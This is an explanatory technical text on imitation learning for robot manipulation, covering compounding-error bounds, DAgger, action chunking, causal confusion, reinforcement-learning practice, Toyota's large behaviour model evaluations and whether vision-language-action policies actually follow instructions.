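The expected loss reaches the full 10 only when the mistakes come at the worst time. Suppose they all come at the first step, where the policy goes wrong with probability 0.1, and that a mistake there ruins the whole rollout. The average error rate is still 0.1/100 = 0.001, but one rollout in ten loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10. If the risk is instead spread evenly across the steps, and the first mistake still ruins the rest of the rollout, the expected loss is about 4.9.

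Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do go this badly. Many household tasks tolerate more error, and a cup that is a centimetre too low may still reach the shelf. But the T² makes the bound rise quickly for long tasks. Doubling the length of a task doubles the total error from isolated mistakes and quadruples the bound.

### Corrections from the demonstrator

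As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose collecting data in the situations that the policy actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The cloned policy then does the task, and the demonstrator says what the right action would have been at each point. The procedure adds these answers to the original data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the demonstrator can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

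After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the situations visited during the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the part that grows with the length of the task is 0.1 for 100 steps, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

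This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. ε_N includes errors in awkward situations as well as clean ones, so it may be well above the error rate on the original demonstrations. Also, u is small only when the demonstrator could recover from the robot's mistake. The demonstrator could correct a cup held too low in a step or two, but could not complete the task once the cup was broken. In that case u is close to T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

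Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. A person supplied the right steering for a racing kart, and a planning program supplied the moves for Super Mario. With two robot arms, it is presumably much harder to name the right action afterwards, because each step consists of 20 numbers.

### Errors in continuous movement

The analysis so far treats each action as right or wrong. But a robot's action is a position or a force, and a copy almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a learner that must reproduce a curve from n exact samples. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its chance of giving exactly the right value stays at zero, so ε in the earlier bound is 1 however many demonstrations there are. For 100 steps, the bound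 is still true but useless, because it permits an extra cost of 10,000 in a task whose total cost can't exceed 100.

For continuous movement, the thing to ask is whether small errors shrink or grow. Let x be the distance in millimetres between a robot's hand and the line it should follow while it balances a broom upright. Suppose that without correction the distance grows by a fifth at every step, and that the policy applies a correction a:

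next x = 1.2x + a

The demonstrator and the copy both start one millimetre off the line. The demonstrator corrects a deviation x by a = −0.25x, so the next x is 0.95x and the deviation shrinks towards zero. The copy has learned a slightly weaker correction, a = −0.15x, so the next x is 1.05x and the deviation grows.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator (mm) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
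| Copy (mm) | 1 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 131.5 |

If the demonstrator never strays more than a millimetre from the line, the copy's action is never wrong by more than a tenth of a millimetre anywhere in the recordings. An engineer who tested the copy on new demonstrations would think it excellent, but when it controls the robot, the robot ends up 13 centimetres off the line.

The broom is unstable because it falls over if nobody corrects it. For systems of this general kind, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that learning from demonstrations alone can fail whatever the method. They construct a family of problems in which the error after T steps of using the learned behaviour is at least proportional to 2^T times the error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. Over twenty steps, the factor 2^T grows to about a million.

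Their more surprising result is about systems that settle down by themselves, where the effect of any push fades exponentially. Even in some of these systems, the error when the policy is used grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, again up to a ceiling. This holds for any policy whose output is a smooth function of the current situation, with or without a fixed amount of random noise added. It also holds however the policy was trained, including with recorded rewards, as long as the robot doesn't try out actions during training.

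The proof imagines two robots whose recordings look identical. They respond differently to deviations in one particular direction, but the demonstrators never deviate in that direction, so the difference never shows. Left alone, both robots settle down. In the first robot this is only because movement in another direction holds the deviation in check, and copying the demonstrator removes the check. With one choice of numbers in their construction, each step then multiplies a deviation by

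1.2 + k in the first robot, and −0.95 + k in the second

where k is the response that the copy happens to have learned in the direction nobody demonstrated. For deviations to shrink, the product has to stay between −1 and 1. The first robot therefore needs a k between −2.2 and −0.2, and the second needs one between −0.05 and 1.95. No value suits both, and the recordings don't reveal which robot the policy is controlling. The best compromise is k = −0.125, and it makes deviations grow by 7.5% a step on either robot.

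Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built on this principle. As training went on, the cloned policy matched held-out demonstrations more closely, but its rollouts got worse. Random commands worked better than any of the learned policies, since the system settles by itself if nothing drives it off course. A diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and executing actions in chunks helped further. This simulation had only one right way to act, so the benefit can't have come from avoiding averaging several right actions.

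These examples were constructed as worst cases, so we can't infer from them how many real tasks are similar. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors grow only modestly under plain behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably steadies the system. In the example of the two robots, a few recordings with deviations in the missing direction would have solved the problem.

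### When action chunks restore stability

A robot ignores its cameras while it carries out a chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions this makes the robot steadier, although one would expect the opposite. Each time the robot runs the policy, it can correct an error, but it can also react wrongly to one. If the robot's motion tends to settle down without correction, running the policy less often can be safer.

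As a simplified example, suppose that a robot's deviations shrink by 10% per step if nothing interferes, but that each time it consults its policy, a wrong reaction may multiply the deviation by 1.5. If the robot consults its policy at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 each time, and the robot soon goes astray. If it acts in chunks of eight steps, the factor from one consultation to the next is 1.5 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.65, so deviations die out. Chunks of four steps would be just long enough for this to happen.

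According to the theorem, once chunks exceed a certain length, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't grow with the length of the task. The required chunk length increases only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system, so it tends to be short. Chunks much longer than that bring little further benefit.

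Only the steps that the robot executes count towards this length. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to a policy that predicts 16 steps but executes only one before predicting again. Zhang and colleagues likewise found, in a simulated task of hanging up a tool, that executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate drastically, whereas the number of steps predicted made little lasting difference.

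The main assumption is that the robot's own dynamics are stable without the policy. If two copies of the robot start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands, they have to end up close together. Arms that receive target positions, as Toyota's do, behave roughly like this, because their low-level controllers pull them towards the target from either side. Machines that receive forces directly often don't. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous. (The theorem also requires each chunk to be a movement that a stable policy would make in some system, though this needn't be the actual robot.)

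The assumption applies to whatever the robot is handling as well as to the arm. If a robot pushes a plate towards the edge of a table, a millimetre's difference in the push may determine whether the plate stays on the table or falls. The task as a whole can therefore be unstable even when the arm is steady.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the demonstrations almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network trained on images with the dashboard covered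 drives well.

In *causal confusion*, a policy fails because it has learned to respond to something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of to what caused the action. The dashboard light is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but fails when the situation changes. The telltale symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, in which a policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than a policy without it. But the policy with the extra information drove only about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions, although these counts varied a good deal between runs.

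In robots, the most likely misleading cue is the robot's own last movement. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Human movement is smooth, so the previous action predicts the next one well, and a policy that receives recent history can do well in training by repeating the previous action. If the arm is still, such a policy predicts that it will stay still. The Toyota model receives readings from the previous time step, so it has access to this kind of cue.

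More recordings of the same kind do little to fix this, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes in those too. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, policies that received the previous action as an input either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without that input or never matched them. Someone has to break the link between the light and braking, for example by switching the light on when the road is clear and recording that the driver doesn't brake.

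De Haan and colleagues automate a version of this test. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a possible account of what the demonstrator was responding to. To choose among these accounts, they either ask the expert about situations where the accounts disagree, or let the network act on different accounts and compare the scores. Asking the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses recordings of people's gaze to direct a cloned policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

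### Recoveries, corrections and practice

The simplest remedy for compounding error is to record demonstrations of the robot recovering from errors. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the robot's commands during some of the demonstrations, so that the robot strays and the demonstrator has to bring it back. The recording keeps the demonstrator's intended commands without the noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the demonstrations are noisy and the system responds smoothly, errors in use grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. This holds even for systems that are unstable without the demonstrator, because the data now include corrections made off the usual path. In simulated running tasks the method did about as well as DAgger, without anyone having to run a half-trained policy. Zhang and colleagues concede that it may not suit very dexterous robots, and random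 jolts are a poor idea in tasks such as pouring coffee, where they can cause spills.

A person can also watch the robot and take over the controls when something goes wrong. Engineers call this human-gated DAgger, and it means the operator does not have to say afterwards what the robot should have done. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, use it to train a model that came between Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.7. They find it good for fixing large mistakes but not sufficient by itself, because taking over disrupts the task, even expert operators vary in quality, and corrections do little to improve subtler aspects such as speed. They therefore combine it with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises a task and training favours the actions that led to better results.

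After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. Every step counts as a cost of 1, and a failure adds a large penalty. A second network, called a *value function*, learns to estimate from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. These estimates make it possible to judge any stretch of movement:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

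Suppose the value function estimates that folding a shirt will take another 300 steps. Fifty steps later, the estimate is 220. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is 30. If it had crumpled the shirt and the new estimate were 310, the advantage would be 300 − 310 − 50 = −60.

Training then proceeds almost as in behaviour cloning. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded movements, good and bad, but its input also includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive label. The labels work much like the quality marks in π0.7, but most of them come from a network that has learned from outcomes, so whether the shirt ended up folded affects what the policy learns.

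Amin and colleagues first trained the system on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it practise particular tasks. In folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. In assembling cardboard boxes, the system made 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round but was twice the original figure by the end of the second.

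On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The company ran these tests itself, with human raters judging success. Two established reinforcement learning methods produced much lower output from the same data, so how the policy uses the data seems to matter as well as the practice.

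The test most relevant to the question of goals used a single orange T-shirt. The researchers laid it flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. People had tightened the definition of success, and the robot's behaviour changed to meet it. The result is good evidence that practice can remove a specific mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the robot would get the collar right on a different garment, because every attempt used the same shirt in the same starting position.

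The system also relies heavily on people to judge its attempts, step in with corrections and reset the scene afterwards. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy. It discovers new ways of doing a task mainly through random variation in its movements and human corrections, so it is unlikely to find a method very different from those in the demonstrations.

### Returning to the wrong place

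In these theorems, stability means staying close to what the demonstrator would have done, or undoing the effect of a disturbance. A policy can correct for disturbances very well and still be heading for the wrong place.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and in training this will work every time. Suppose that the hand halves its distance to the spot beside the bowl at each step, and that someone moves the cup 30 centimetres along the counter but leaves the bowl where it was. Starting 40 centimetres from the spot, the hand moves to 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5 centimetres away, and closes on empty air. If someone pushes the arm aside, it returns to the same spot.

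This policy is stable in the sense that any disturbance to the hand dies away. It would also pass a test of error correction, and an observer might well conclude that the robot was trying to get the cup. Moving the cup would show otherwise, because the hand would not follow it.

More recoveries wouldn't necessarily help. Demonstrators who bring a straying hand back to the cup also bring it back to the spot beside the bowl, so the new recordings are equally consistent with reaching for either. Practice with rewards has the same problem. If the cup is beside the bowl in every attempt, reaching for either place earns the same reward, and the value function can't distinguish them. Once the cup moves separately from the bowl during practice, grasping beside the bowl starts to fail, and training can favour movements that depend on the cup itself. Somebody has to arrange for that separation, and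 to do it on purpose they first have to suspect that the robot is relying on the bowl.

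## How reliably do large behaviour models complete tasks?

A robot that completes a task on video may fail on its next nine attempts, so measuring its reliability takes many trial runs, or rollouts, and more of them than most people expect. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 rollouts, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Even 50 successes in 50 rollouts are compatible with a policy that fails once in every 14 attempts. On the project page for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros and colleagues put the typical uncertainty from 50 rollouts at 20 to 30 percentage points and suggest that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

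### How the Toyota laboratory tested its models

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a policy better at each of them. They compared three kinds of policy with the same architecture. A *single-task policy* learns one task from scratch. A *pretrained model* learns from the whole multitask collection of about 1,700 hours. A *fine-tuned model* starts as the pretrained model and then trains further on demonstrations of one task. Because the fine-tuned model also specialises in one task, good results from it would be evidence that broad training helps, but not that one network can do every household task.

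The tests consisted of 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Under each set of conditions, each policy attempted every real task 50 times and every simulated task about 200 times. On the real robots, evaluators arranged the objects by matching the live camera view to a picture of the intended scene. They ran each policy once from that arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was in control, then set up the next arrangement. A second group rechecked about 27% of the scored rollouts, and the success rates they found differed from the originals by 2.3%.

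Barreiros and colleagues scored the rollouts in two ways. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts in which the robot finished the whole task. *Task completion* is the average share of a task's milestones that the robot reached, such as grasping an apple. For real robots, people answered yes-or-no questions about each milestone while watching the robot. In simulation, a program checked conditions such as whether the centre of the apple was close enough to the centre of a bin.

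Barreiros and colleagues also repeated many of the tests under distribution shift. In simulation, they used unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds, camera settings and colours. With real robots, they used a station where nobody had recorded the fine-tuning demonstrations, or new objects among added clutter. They had informally tried many kinds of changes beforehand and avoided those that would make the policies fail from a large number of starting arrangements, since a test that every policy fails doesn't help to compare them. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the policies cope with change in general.

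The absolute success rates need similar caution. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for tasks that the policies would complete about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that rate. They note that they could have raised or lowered the rates by changing the difficulty of the starting positions or the number of demonstrations. The study therefore provides good evidence about which training method works better, but much weaker evidence about how often a robot would succeed in someone's kitchen.

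### Where broad training helped

The table shows how often the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin. Tasks are "familiar" if they were in the pretraining data and "new" otherwise. Both policies trained on demonstrations of each task, including new ones, before being tested on it.

| Tasks and measure | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
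| Familiar, simulated: success | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Familiar, real: success | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated: success | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated: success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, simulated: task completion | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New and long, real: success | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| New and long, real: task completion | 4 of 5 | not tested |

(The five real comparisons under distribution shift come from three tasks, some of which the laboratory tested under both kinds of shift.)

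The clearest result is the rise from 3 to 10 among the familiar simulated tasks. For each task, the tests had at most a 5% risk of finding a difference that wasn't there, so about one of the 16 tasks might show a difference by chance, which matters much less for a count of 10 than for a count of 3. Both kinds of policy did worse on most tasks when conditions changed, and the overall gap between them widened. Broad training seems to have improved the policies' robustness more than their performance in the conditions they had trained for.

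The long tasks were much harder. In one, the robot has to core an apple, take a knife from a pot and unsheathe it, halve and slice the apple, then wipe the knife, sheathe it and put it back. Success rates were low, as Barreiros and colleagues had expected, so most of the evidence comes from how much of each task was completed. In the apple task and in fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, the fine-tuned model always completed at least part of the task, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it. The single-task policy never finished setting a breakfast table, while the fine-tuned model sometimes did.

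Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations a new task required in the study by Barreiros and colleagues, which *Science Robotics* has since published. *Data from: A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2026) contains the results of the individual rollouts and lists 229 demonstrations for the breakfast-table task. With 15% of them, or about 34, the fine-tuned model got significantly further through the task than a single-task policy trained on all 229. In simulation, the fine-tuned model needed less than 30% of the data to match a single-task policy on new long tasks. Overall, Barreiros and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model needed three to five times less data.

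To test how much the amount of pretraining data mattered, the researchers pretrained separate models on a quarter, half and all of the laboratory's tasks, and on all of them plus the public recordings. When the models had only 15% of the demonstrations for a new simulated task, each increase in pretraining data improved performance significantly. The improvement was smooth across the sizes they tried. With plenty of demonstrations for the new task, a model with less pretraining might be good enough.

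Chance in training still affects all these comparisons. Training the same network twice on the same data produces two somewhat different policies, because the process involves random choices. The statistics account for variation between rollouts but not for variation between training runs, which would have taken a lot of resources to measure.

### A robot that didn't start

Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was significantly worse than the single-task policy on one familiar task, turning a cup upside down in simulation. It succeeded in 67 of 200 rollouts. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot was still in its starting pose when time ran out. Leaving out those 89 rollouts raises the model's success rate from 34% to 60%.

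The still openings of some training recordings are a plausible cause, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained model had learned from them and did much better on this task before fine-tuning. Removing the openings improved single-task policies in simulation, but the pretrained model got worse because it more often started a task that nobody had asked for. Barreiros and colleagues therefore kept the openings for pretraining and cut them from the task-specific data in simulation.

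The robot no longer got stuck under distribution shift. This is easier to explain if the policy responds to each scene much as it learned in training to respond to similar ones. A robot that stays still would then keep receiving nearly the same images, and would likely stay still until a change in the images led to a different response. The result is odd if we think of the policy as trying to turn the cup over, since unfamiliar lighting gives it no new reason to begin.

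### The general model and a scaling error

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model had some success on every familiar task under normal conditions, so one network had learned many tasks. But it did not consistently outperform policies trained on a single task. Across the simulated tasks as a whole, its performance was not detectably different from theirs. On real robots, it did worse than the single-task policies under normal conditions and at unfamiliar stations, and about the same with unfamiliar objects. In eight comparisons on individual real tasks, it was significantly worse in three and never significantly better. Barreiros and colleagues partly attribute these results to the model's small language component. They report promising early signs from larger vision-language-action models, but had not tested those models rigorously.

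After finishing the tests, they also found a mistake in the pretraining. Different robots move over different distances, so the training procedure converts each movement to a common scale, on which most values lie between −1 and 1:

scaled value = 2 × (x − low)/(high − low) − 1

x is the original value, and low and high mark the range that covers all but the most extreme 2% of the data at either end. Suppose one robot's movements range from −10 to 10 centimetres and another's from −5 to 5. A movement of 4 centimetres by the first robot should become 0.4. If the procedure uses the second robot's range by mistake, the movement becomes 0.8, which means 8 centimetres on the first robot's scale, so the network learns a movement twice as long as the one the demonstrator made.

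An error of this kind affected some of the examples in every batch of pretraining data. Repeating the real tests would have cost too much, so Barreiros and colleagues trained a corrected model and tested it in simulation on familiar tasks. The correction made little difference under normal conditions but improved performance under distribution shift. Because the single-task policies had no pretraining, the error probably made the study understate the benefits of pretraining. Nobody has measured the size of this effect on a real robot. Barreiros and colleagues also found that the choice of data scaling often mattered more than changes to the network or the learning method. When two laboratories scale their data differently, a difference in performance between their networks may therefore be due to the scaling.

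### Adding pictures, text and other robots

A robot's recordings cover only a small range of objects and words. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other kinds of data can fill the gap. *Co-training* means training a policy on recordings from the robot it will control together with data from other sources. The researchers, most of them at the same Toyota laboratory, trained 89 VLAs on different mixtures of data, drawn from about 4,000 hours of robot and human activity and 50 million image-text pairs. They tested them in 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones.

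Compared with training only on the Toyota robot's recordings, adding any of four kinds of data to the mixture helped the policies cope with changed conditions, new tasks and instructions: general questions and answers about images, written descriptions of the robot's movements, written descriptions of videos of people, and recordings from other kinds of robot. None of them had a statistically significant effect on familiar tasks. This fits the earlier Toyota results, in which broad training also helped most when the robot faced something unfamiliar.

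The form of the data made a large difference. Written descriptions of cooking videos were useful. Lin and colleagues also had a network compress the same kind of video into a short code for each movement, but these codes helped only when there was little data from the robot itself. Codes for the robot's own movements gave no significant benefit, and one type made the policies worse at new tasks. Having the model write out intermediate reasoning before it moved also did not improve its performance in simulation.

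Lin and colleagues also found that training on robot recordings alone damaged the language and image understanding the network had gained in earlier training, and that the useful additions preserved it. This may be why text helped so much. The recordings already covered how to grasp and place things but contained little about what "red food" means.

A model that combined all four useful additions succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at eight simulated tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations. Lin and colleagues call this a 36.4% improvement over the model trained only on robot data, which would have scored about 53% if they mean a relative increase, or about 36% if they mean percentage points. The objects and surroundings in these tasks had appeared in the training data, but some tasks combined familiar actions in new ways, such as putting an object where the robot had previously put only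 other objects. On real robots, the combined model averaged 69.4% task completion when picking up named or described objects and putting them in the right place, including objects that were not in the Toyota robot's recordings.

The researchers then fine-tuned the combined model on three long real tasks: packing a bag, putting ingredients into soup and storing clean dishes. These took 13 steps and 93 seconds on average. With 200 demonstrations and 30 test rollouts per task, the model averaged 90.2% task completion. The model without co-training and the single-task policies did significantly worse, mostly because they lacked precision. For example, they often failed to get the cap onto a bottle or to grasp a transparent cup.

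The 90.2% figure does not measure progress since the apple-slicing tests, because the tasks and networks were different and a laboratory can make its tasks easier or harder. Both studies also come from the organisation that built the models. The earlier study used blind testing on its real robots, which reduces the risk that evaluators favour one policy over another but does not address the choice of tasks. Outsiders can check the earlier study's statistics using its public data, but they would need robots and the trained networks to check the behaviour.

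### What the Atlas video adds

A video that Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics released on 20 August shows the humanoid robot Atlas sorting parts of another robot. Atlas takes legs from a cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf. It then pulls out a bin on the lower shelf and puts face plates in it. Finally, it moves the remaining parts into a truck by the handful. Boston Dynamics says that the video is uncut and that a single policy controlled the whole sequence, including the steps and squats. The policy received a new instruction in words at the start of each of the three stages, so it did not decide for itself when to move from the legs to the face plates.

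The video is evidence that the approach can work on a walking robot. The Toyota arms stood at a table, whereas this policy also had to place the robot's feet and position its torso. But a policy with almost any success rate could produce one successful run, and a company would presumably not publish a failed one. The announcement gives no success rates. Boston Dynamics says it tests its policies on a suite of tasks and can run them at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations without much loss of performance, but readers can't tell how large a loss that allows.

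Early versions of the policy did not react sensibly when a part fell on the floor or the lid of the bin closed. The engineers recorded demonstrations of the robot recovering from such disturbances and retrained the network on them using the same method, after which the policy could recover. This result agrees with the theory that demonstrations should include departures from the usual path. It is weaker evidence that the robot was pursuing an outcome, because people had shown it what to do after that kind of mishap.

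### What success and partial completion measure

Success rate and task completion can differ widely for the same policy. This can happen, for example, when a task has 13 steps in a fixed order, the robot has the same chance of completing each step, and one failure ends the rollout.

| Chance of completing each step | Success rate | Average task completion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 18% |
| 80% | 5% | 29% |
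| 90% | 25% | 52% |
| 95% | 51% | 71% |
| 99% | 88% | 93% |

With 50 rollouts, the first two policies would be hard to distinguish by success rate, since one would probably succeed at most once and the other two or three times. Task completion separates them more clearly, which is why it was so useful for the long tasks. The table also shows that a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time still fails to finish a long task about half the time.

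A robot can have a high average for task completion without ever finishing the task. If it always reaches 12 of 13 milestones but never the last, it scores 92%. Another robot could get the same score by finishing perfectly in 92% of rollouts and doing nothing in the rest. The difference would matter to a householder who wanted the dishes put away.

Measured success also depends on how long the evaluator waits. When the Toyota laboratory tested its policies on turning a mug the right way up, they unexpectedly did better on real robots than in simulation. Simulated rollouts ended at a fixed time limit, while a person decided when to stop the real ones. When Barreiros and colleagues applied the simulation's time limit to the real rollouts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level, because the policy had often been too slow to finish in time.

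Neither score shows whether the policy was pursuing an outcome, because a dependable routine can score just as highly in familiar conditions. For example, the coffee robot that reaches for the spot beside the bowl would succeed every time as long as nobody moved the cup.

A low score also does not show that the robot lacked a goal. Someone wearing thick gloves might try for a minute to cap a bottle and still fail. A robot that went back to the cap five times before time ran out would get the same score for that milestone as one that knocked the cap away and moved on. The first robot's behaviour is much better evidence of a goal, but people would have to look at what the robot did after each failure to find that evidence.

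Reaching milestones in order doesn't show that the robot planned ahead, even when a later step depends on an earlier one. In the apple task, the robot takes the knife from the pot and later slices the apple. It would earn the same credit whether it took the knife because slicing requires one or because demonstrators reached for the pot whenever they had finished with the corer.

A policy that passes tests under distribution shift, such as new lighting and new objects, can't depend entirely on the exact appearance of its training scenes. But turning the cup over was the right result both before and after the lighting changed, so a sufficiently robust routine would also pass. The laboratory's simulated breakfast scenes are more demanding in this respect because different tasks begin from arrangements that look the same, and only the instruction indicates whether the robot should move the kiwi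 or the banana.

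## Do these models follow the instruction or repeat a familiar movement?

In many robot tests, unlike in the breakfast scenes, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. If all the recorded demonstrations with a certain cabinet involve opening it, a robot that opens the cabinet when told to may be responding to the words or only to the sight of the cabinet.

### A benchmark that gives the task away

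LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove or in a drawer. Researchers usually report results for four groups of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. The Spatial group tests whether the robot can find an object from a description of its position, the Object group whether it picks the right kind of object, and the Goal group whether it does the right thing with the object. The Long group has tasks with more steps. Several policies now succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that LIBERO uses the same tasks, objects and phrasing for training and testing.

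In the Spatial and Object groups, and in most of the Long group, each starting scene belongs to only one task. The ten Goal tasks all start from the same scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained normally with one that never received an instruction in training or testing. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested finished policies without the instruction, including π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released between π0 and π∗0.6. The table gives success rates from both experiments.

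| | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Trained and tested without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| π0.5, tested with instructions | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, tested without instructions | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |

A policy that picked one of the ten Goal tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time, and the policies without instructions did roughly that. In the other groups, the policy that had never received an instruction came close to the one that had, so a high score there is poor evidence of instruction-following. Removing the instructions lowered π0.5's success rate more, and π0's far more, from 94.2% to 18.5% on average. But an empty instruction is probably unfamiliar to a policy trained with instructions, so these drops may overstate how much the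 policies depended on what the words meant.

The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, Lian and colleagues found that a policy without the instruction succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a policy with it. With 50 attempts per task, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Instructions mattered more when the test scenes differed from the training scenes. After training on varied recordings of real robots, a policy without instructions succeeded in almost none of its attempts in a simulator, while a similar policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2%.

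### How much an instruction can be worth

Xu and colleagues use information theory to explain why ordinary training permits this. Let V be what the robot sees, L the instruction and A the recorded movement. The entropy H(A | V) measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the movement remains once the robot has seen the scene. It is also the lowest average loss that any policy could reach from the images alone, if the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movement. Reading the instruction as well can reduce this loss by at most

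gain = H(A | V) − H(A | V, L)

For a given scene, the instruction reveals exactly as much about the movement as the movement reveals about the instruction. The gain is therefore also

gain = H(L | V) − H(L | V, A) ≤ H(L | V)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty about the instruction can't be negative. In words, the gain from reading the instruction is at most the uncertainty about the task once the policy has seen the scene. (This treats different wordings of one task as the same instruction.)

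| Tasks recorded in the scene | Calculation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| Two tasks, split 95/5 | 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 | 0.29 bits |
| Two tasks, split evenly | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 bit |

The ten Goal tasks, which are equally common, give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Suppose that 95% of the recordings in a kitchen show someone putting a mug on the rack and 5% show someone putting it in the sink. If the householder asks for the two tasks in the same proportions, a policy that ignores the instruction and copies the tasks as often as they appear in the recordings does what the householder asked in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of attempts. But when the householder asks for the sink, the mug ends up there only one time in 20. These requests are too rare to lower the average much.

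The bound limits what a policy can gain by reading the instruction, but doesn't prove that a policy will ignore it. Xu and colleagues argue that training drifts towards a policy that uses only images because it is simpler, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The bound also applies to every moment of a recording. Once the demonstrator's arm is above the sink, the image shows which task is under way, and the instruction adds little from then on. Even in an evenly split scene, the words matter mostly for a few early movements.

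### When the scene triggers its usual task

To test whether a policy follows its instructions, researchers need to change the required movement and see whether the policy's behaviour changes with it. LIBERO-Plus, an extended version of LIBERO, keeps the task the same and changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise, the robot's starting pose or the wording of the instruction, so it mostly doesn't test this. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports that rewording caused the second smallest drop in performance of the seven changes, 25.3%, and concludes that policies don't attend to language. But the drop suggests that wording did affect these policies, even when the meaning stayed the same. A policy that ignored the words entirely would perform just as well after they changed.

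Another variant, LIBERO-PRO, is stricter. One test swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and another keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. When Xu and colleagues ran these tests, π0.5 succeeded in about 21% of attempts after the swap and in under 1% with the changed instruction. π0 and the open-source model OpenVLA scored zero on both.

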